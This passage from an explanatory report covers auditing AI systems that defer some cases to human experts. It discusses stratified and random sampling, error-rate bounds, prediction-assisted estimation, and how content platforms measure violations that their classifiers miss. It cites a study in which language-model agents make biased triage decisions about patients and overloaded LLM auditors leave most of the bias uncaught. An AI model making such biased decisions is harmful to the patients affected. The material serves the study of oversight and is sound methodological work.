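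Whether more escalation is worthwhile depends on how much worse the reviewer becomes with the added work. In the running example, adding the middle level raises the expert's workload from 1,000 to 4,000 cases. Suppose the expert tires and sometimes approves the model's wrong answers, but introduces no new errors. The expert would still catch more errors than with the smaller workload unless they overlooked more than 53% of the errors in the queue. Once the cost of reviews is included, the change is worthwhile only if the expert overlooks less than about 18%.

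A reviewer with too many cases may also fail to reach some of them. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, distinguishes this from judging cases poorly. In a simulated disaster, language-model agents decide which patients get hospital beds, and other agents audit the decisions. Patients come in pairs that are identical except for one attribute, such as nationality or religion. Arslan counts a pair as biased if the two patients receive different outcomes, and so can identify biased decisions whether or not an auditor reviewed them.

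The auditors caught 81.6% of biased pairs when they had enough capacity to review them all. When they could review only one decision per time step, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased pairs and caught 85.7% of those. The share of biased pairs that nobody caught rose from 18.4% to 43.8%. Someone who checked only the completed reviews would have found no sign of this increase, because the auditors caught a similar share of the biased pairs they reviewed in both settings.

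Arslan then reordered the queue so that the auditors first reviewed decisions that denied treatment or whose rationale mentioned a protected attribute. With the same capacity, they reached 91.7% of biased pairs, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). The share of biased pairs caught also rose, from 56.2% to 79.2%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.092). The percentages imply that the overloaded auditors faced only 32 biased pairs, reviewed 21 and caught 18.

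The study used one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and has not been peer-reviewed. Its auditors were also language models, so their judgement staying steady under load doesn't show that people's would too.

### Choosing cases and measuring misses

Both simulations support giving reviewers the cases where they are most likely to prevent harm. But these cases don't represent the rest, and choosing them better makes them even less representative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) therefore treats measurement as a separate job, in which people check flagged cases to estimate false alarms and sample unflagged cases to estimate misses.

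Suppose the team in the running example has 100 spare reviews. If it uses them on the autonomous cases that look most suspicious, it might find and correct 30 errors, compared with about 6 if it draws autonomous cases at random. Reviewing the suspicious cases prevents more errors today, but their 30% error rate doesn't apply to the remaining cases. Reviewing random cases leaves about 24 more errors uncorrected, but it gives an estimate of the error rate across all 9,000 autonomous cases.

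The team can review both suspicious and random cases, but it has to record why it chose each one. If it pooled the results from 100 suspicious cases and 100 random ones, it would count 36 errors in 200 reviews, or 18%. That is almost three times the true error rate for autonomous cases.

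## How should cases the model handled alone be audited?

The 100 random reviews in the last example would find about 6 errors, but by chance they could find as few as 2 or as many as 11. The number of reviews a team needs depends on how precise the estimate has to be.

Suppose the team draws 450 of the 9,000 autonomous cases at random, and an expert who is always right reviews them. At the true error rate of 6.3%, the expert finds about 28 errors. In 95% of such audits, the estimated rate falls within this distance of the true one:

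$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0633\times 0.9367}{450}}\approx 0.0225$$

The team can therefore report an error rate of 6.3%, give or take 2.3 points. The total number of cases hardly affects this margin, so a system with 900,000 autonomous cases would also need about 450 reviews to reach it. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

But an overall rate doesn't tell the team which cases to defer. About 150 of the 450 cases come from the middle level, where the estimate is 15%, give or take 5.7 points. That range includes 10%, the rate above which deferral is worthwhile.

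### Splitting the sample by confidence

The team can do better by deciding in advance how many cases to draw from each level, which statisticians call stratified sampling. If level $h$ holds a share $W_h$ of the autonomous cases and has an error rate of $p_h$, and the team reviews $n_h$ of its cases, the estimate and its margin are

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h,\qquad 1.96\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

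The margin is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. This product is 2/3 × 0.14, or 0.093, for the high level and 1/3 × 0.357, or 0.119, for the middle level. The high level should therefore get 198 of the 450 reviews (44%), and the middle level the other 252. This allocation lowers the margin to 2.0 points, which a simple random audit would need about 590 reviews to match.

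| How the team draws 450 cases | High level | Middle level | Errors found | Margin, all autonomous cases | Margin, middle level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 300 | about 150 | 28 | 2.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Best split for the overall rate | 198 | 252 | 42 | 2.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Middle level only | 0 | 450 | 68 | No estimate | 3.3 points |

With 252 reviews, the typical range for the middle level is 10.6% to 19.4%, just above the 10% threshold. But results vary by chance, and the range would exclude 10% in only about 60% of such audits, compared with about 40% of simple random audits. A team that acts on its best estimate, without requiring 95% confidence, would correctly defer the middle level about 99% of the time.

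The best split depends on the error rates the audit is meant to measure, so the team must start with a guess and adjust it later. A bad guess widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the team weights the results correctly.

The general formula for cases with different chances of review is the inverse probability weighting described earlier:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{\text{audited } i}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

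Here $N$ is the number of autonomous cases, $y_i$ is 1 if the model was wrong, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the team reviews case $i$. In the split audit, $\pi_i$ is 3.3% at the high level and 8.4% at the middle level, so each error found represents about 30 errors at the high level and 12 at the middle level. If the expert finds 4 errors at the high level and 38 at the middle level, the estimated total is 574 errors, or 6.4% of the 9,000 cases. Without the weights, the estimated error rate would be 42 out of 450, or 9.3%.

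### When the harm is rare

If the expert finds no errors at all, the margin formula gives zero, as though the team had proved that the model never fails. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean audit very unlikely. At a rate of $p$, all $n$ reviews are clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

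If a team reviews $n$ randomly chosen cases that the model handled alone and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate among such cases is below about $3/n$, a bound known as the rule of three.

To show that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a team therefore needs to review about 30,000 cases without finding it, more than three times as many as the model handled alone in the running example. If the team finds the harm once, it needs to review about 47,000 cases in total. Even if the model causes the harm in only 1 in 20,000 cases, the chance of finding none in 30,000 reviews is 22%.

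If a harm costs $C$ times as much as a review, leaving the cases to the model is worthwhile when the harm rate is below $1/C$. By the rule above, showing that the rate is this low takes about $3C$ reviews that find no harm, which together cost about as much as three harms. That expense can be justified for a system that will decide millions of cases, but usually not for one that will decide a few thousand.

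The team needs fewer reviews if it knows where the harm can occur. If only the 2% of requests that involve payments can cause it, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 is a rate of 1 in 200 among those requests, and 600 clean reviews of them are enough. If other requests can also cause the harm, an audit of payment requests alone will miss those cases.

### Using predictions to save reviews

A team could also have a second model check every answer, then use the expert's reviews to correct for that model's mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea for scientific measurements. In audit terms, let $f(x)$ be the checker's prediction that the model is wrong on a case. The estimate is

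$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{\text{unreviewed } i} f(x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{\text{reviewed } i}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)$$

where $N$ is now the number of unreviewed cases.

Suppose the checker flags 5% of the unreviewed answers. On the 450 reviewed ones, it flags 2 correct answers and misses 8 errors. It therefore undercounts by 6 in 450, or 1.3 points, and the corrected estimate is 6.3%. The margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

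where the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the checker's mistakes and of its predictions. This comes to 1.4 points, for which a simple random audit would need nearly 1,100 reviews.

A biased checker doesn't bias the result. If it predicted an error rate 10 points too high everywhere, both averages would rise by 10 points and their difference would stay the same. This holds only if the team chooses the reviewed cases at random and doesn't train the checker on them. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator".

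A bad checker can still make the estimate less precise. One that flagged 5% of answers at random would widen the margin from 2.3 points to about 3. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the estimate that multiplies every prediction by a weight $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the checker, and setting $\lambda=1$ gives the formula above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and with a suitable $\lambda$ its variance is no larger than that of an audit without predictions.

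Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use the predictions to decide which cases to review. With $\xi_i=1$ for reviewed cases and 0 for the others, their estimate over all $N$ cases is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(f(x_i)+\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(x_i)}\right)$$

This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator for abstaining classifiers, except that the team sets the probabilities $\pi(x)$ itself and so knows them exactly. The variance is lowest when $\pi(x)$ is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error,

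$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\mid x\big]}$$

The split into 198 and 252 reviews follows this rule if each level's error rate is taken as the prediction for every case in that level.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method by hiding known answers and counting how many labels it needed for a given precision.

| Quantity estimated | Labels saved compared with a random sample | Labels saved compared with a random sample plus predictions |
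|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Relationship between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

Except in the income data, most of the saving in labels came from the predictions rather than from choosing which cases to label. For every 100 labels that a plain random sample needed to estimate Biden's approval, using predictions took about 20, and adding active selection reduced that to about 15. An audit may save fewer labels, because the checker has to predict where another model is wrong, which is harder than predicting people's political opinions from details such as party affiliation.

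Active selection also depends on a good estimate of the checker's uncertainty. Suppose a confident answer has only a 0.1% chance of review under the rule. An error found in that review counts as 1,000 errors and raises the estimated error rate for 9,000 cases by 11 percentage points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their rule with uniform sampling. In an equal mix with a uniform 5% chance, the same answer has a 2.6% chance of review, and an error there counts as about 39.

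In one of their tests, a model trained on only 10 examples made active selection less efficient than random sampling with the same predictions. Updating the model after every 100 new labels fixed this. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the problem by considering only smooth sampling rules and learning which gives the lowest variance.

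### Finding errors and estimating how many there are

An audit can also aim to correct as many errors as possible, and targeted review can find many more of them than random review. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) scores each candidate twice, once as they are and once with sex, race and age group set to those of the advantaged group. A rejected candidate counts as harmed if the second score would have been high enough to advance. Reviewing the 5% of decisions where the two scores differed most found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%.

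The test set had 14,653 people, about 132 of whom counted as harmed. The targeted 5% of decisions, 733 in total, included about 73 of them, a rate of 10% compared with 0.9% for everyone. A company that treated the targeted reviews as representative would overestimate the problem elevenfold. The remaining harmed candidates were much harder to find, and reaching 80% of them required reviewing 34% of all decisions.

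These figures are weak evidence about real hiring. Barach trained the scoring model on census data, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for "advance". The same calculation ranks the decisions and determines which candidates count as harmed, and no person checked whether those candidates had been treated unfairly.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) needs both random and risk-based audits, and it runs them separately, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It examines about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it selects other returns by risk to recover money.

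Henderson and colleagues combine the two in a method called Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS). A model predicts how much each return understates the tax due, and the method groups returns with similar predictions. To choose a return, it picks a group at random, favouring groups with higher predicted amounts, then picks a return at random from that group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so inverse probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers. One setting controls how strongly the method favours high-risk returns.

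The researchers tested this on IRS research audits from 2006 to 2014, choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, as most real audit results do. The table shows averages over 20 runs. Bias and spread are percentages of the true average understatement, and the last column is the share of audits that recovered less than $200.

| Selection method | Money recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found almost nothing |
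|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts (greedy) | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| ABS, favouring revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ABS, favouring precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

ABS recovered nearly as much money as greedy selection and had almost no bias, but its estimates varied widely. Counting both bias and spread, the greedy estimate was typically off by about 19% and the more precise version of ABS by about 25%. An agency that needed only one year's figure might therefore do better with the greedy estimate. Averaging several years would reduce the spread but not the bias, and the agency could measure the bias only by auditing returns that the greedy method would have skipped. Henderson and colleagues consider an estimate unacceptable for many public uses if it has no guarantee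 against bias.

A deferral team can make the same compromise by giving every case the model handled alone some chance of review, and suspicious cases a higher chance. The split audit does this on a small scale.

### Choosing past answers to learn from

Some audits serve mainly to improve future routing. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends each prompt to one of several language models and normally doesn't learn how good the answer was. The system can have up to $m$ of its $T$ answers scored by a person or a stronger model. It can request a score at any later time, so it doesn't have to decide immediately whether to check an answer.

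Their algorithm, LimBanFeed, represents each prompt as a list of numbers $x$ and assumes that the expected score of each model's answer is a weighted sum of those numbers. It sends the prompt to the model with the highest optimistic estimate. After a model has answered $T/m$ prompts, LimBanFeed looks back over all the unscored prompts that this model has answered and requests a score for the one that maximises

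$$\det\big(V+xx^{\top}\big)$$

where $V$ is a matrix that summarises the prompts already scored for that model.

Suppose prompts about programming are represented by (1, 0) and prompts about law by (0, 1). If the system has scores for nine programming prompts and one law prompt, and $V$ started as the identity matrix, its diagonal entries are now 10 and 2. Scoring another programming prompt would raise the determinant from 20 to 22, and scoring another law prompt would raise it to 30, so LimBanFeed requests a score for a law prompt.

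In a simulation with six models and 60,000 prompts, the researchers compared this method with one that could request scores only for the current prompt. With 1,000 scores, looking back at earlier prompts reduced regret by 5%, from 3,790 to 3,583. With 10,000 scores, it reduced regret by 28%, from 2,538 to 1,839. When each request revealed the scores of all six models' answers, looking back made little difference and was slightly worse with small budgets.

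The proven upper bound on regret is of order $dT\sqrt{K/m}$, ignoring logarithms, where $d$ is the length of $x$, $K$ is the number of models and $m$ is the number of scores. Quadrupling the number of scores should therefore halve the bound. In the simulation, going from 5,000 to 20,000 scores reduced actual regret by about a third.

A deferral system that stores its autonomous answers could use the same approach, but the chosen reviews wouldn't give its overall error rate. LimBanFeed picks the single most informative prompt, so the others have no chance of selection and weighting can't make the sample representative. Any conclusions about unscored prompts depend on the weighted-sum assumption, and the team would still need some random reviews to check that assumption.

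### How video and social platforms measure what they miss

Large platforms face the same problem, because their classifiers remove some prohibited posts and miss others. YouTube reports a violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules, excluding spam. To estimate it, YouTube samples views and sends the videos to reviewers. A video with a million views is therefore far more likely to be chosen than one with ten, so the rate reflects how much prohibited content people watch.

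*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google paid for, describes how YouTube samples views for review. YouTube sorts views into four groups by a classifier's risk score and puts views of videos without a score in a fifth. It reviews thousands of views a day and adjusts the number from each group based on violation rates over the previous 90 days.

Barnett tested this on an invented population in which 0.2% of views broke the rules. With 4,000 reviews a day, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 reviews to match that. The margin of error for one day is therefore about 0.11 points, or about half the rate. Over three months it falls to about 0.01 points, which matches the margin YouTube published for the first quarter of 2021 (0.18%, give or take 0.01 points).

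Meta's equivalent measure, prevalence, also comes from labelled samples. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth quarter of 2025. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

### When the auditor is wrong

Meta attributes the apparent rise on Instagram to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. If that is right, the measured rate rose by about half because reviewers labelled the samples differently, while what users saw hardly changed. A new rule can have the same effect. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025.

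Reviewers' false alarms matter most where real errors are rare. Suppose auditors in the running example miss 10% of the model's errors and wrongly reject 2% of its correct answers. At the middle level they would measure an error rate of 15.2%, close to the true 15%. At the high level they would measure 3.8%, almost twice the true 2%. If the team knows the auditors' own error rates, it can correct this:

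$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{0.0376-0.02}{0.90-0.02}=0.02$$

If a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases, auditors who wrongly flag even 1 in 1,000 harmless cases would make it look about 11 times as common as it is. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent error. Someone also has to check a sample of the answers the auditors approved, to estimate how many errors they miss.

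To measure the detection rate, a team needs a sample that deliberately includes a much higher share of defects than ordinary work. In Jarmak's example, 100 items drawn at random from ordinary work contain only 2 defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a sample with 40 defective items, each miss would change it by 2.5 points. The team then has to reweight any overall accuracy figure to reflect how rare defects are in real work.

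Auditors who see the model's answer may be too quick to accept it. If that led them to approve half of its errors, they would measure an error rate of 7.5% at the middle level, and the team would wrongly leave those cases to the model. To avoid this, auditors can decide each case before seeing the model's answer. If that takes too long for every case, the team can do it for a random part of the audit and compare the error rate there with the rate in the rest. Mixing audited cases into the expert's normal queue also helps, because the expert can't tell which answers the model was confident about.

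Meta plans to use AI tools to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If AI labels replaced human ones, any errors in the AI labels would affect the published figure. Meta could avoid this by using the AI labels as predictions and correcting them with a random sample of human labels, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do.

### Lost outcomes and old audits

Some decisions can't be checked afterwards. A doctor who reviews a photograph of a skin lesion a year later can't order the biopsy that would have settled the diagnosis at the time. But an auditor can check a customer-support answer against the refund policy if the team kept the question, the answer and the policy as it stood that day.

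Leaving out audited cases that the expert can't settle brings back the selective labels problem. Suppose the expert can't settle 90 of the 450 audited cases and finds 23 errors in the other 360. The sample's error rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the model was right on all 90, to 25%, if it was wrong on all of them. Dropping the 90 gives 6.4%, which is correct only if the model was wrong equally often on those cases and the rest. Auditing soon after the decision reduces the number of lost outcomes, unless the outcome takes months to appear.

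An audit also goes out of date as the model or the cases change. If the 9,000 autonomous cases arrive over ten weeks, the team could review 45 a week instead of 450 at the end. Each week's estimate would then have a margin of error of about 7 points, so a doubling of the error rate to 12.7% could look like chance. Pooling four weeks reduces the margin to 3.6 points, but recent changes show up more slowly. Barnett suggests that YouTube calculate its averages over periods of several lengths, since similar results would indicate a stable rate.

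Long gaps between published figures make it harder for outsiders to notice changes. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would publish these reports twice a year from 2026 instead of every quarter.

### Before the decision or after it

A team can audit a model's answer before or after it takes effect. Auditing it before amounts to deferring a random case to the expert. If the expert is always right and the model's answer is recorded, both methods give the same label, but they affect people differently.

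In the split audit, reviewing the 450 cases beforehand would cost 450 and prevent about 42 errors worth 418, so the net cost of the information would be only about 32. Reviewing them afterwards would cost the same, but the errors would already have caused harm. The team could still refund a customer or recall a patient, and it would struggle to justify not doing so once it had found the error. However, reviewing cases beforehand makes people wait, which may be dangerous in an emergency.

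An audit can burden the person being audited. Henderson and colleagues found that more than half of the random tax audits in their tests turned up almost nothing. They note that people may see such audits as unfair and comply less afterwards. Checking a stored answer requires nothing from the customer, but someone has to read the customer's messages.

Sometimes no review can supply the missing outcome, because the outcome depends on what the system did. A merchant that wants to check the purchases it declines has to let some of them through. Like exploratory lending, this changes what happens to people, so it needs a stronger justification than rereading a file. The merchant could limit its losses by letting through only small purchases, but it would then learn nothing about large ones.
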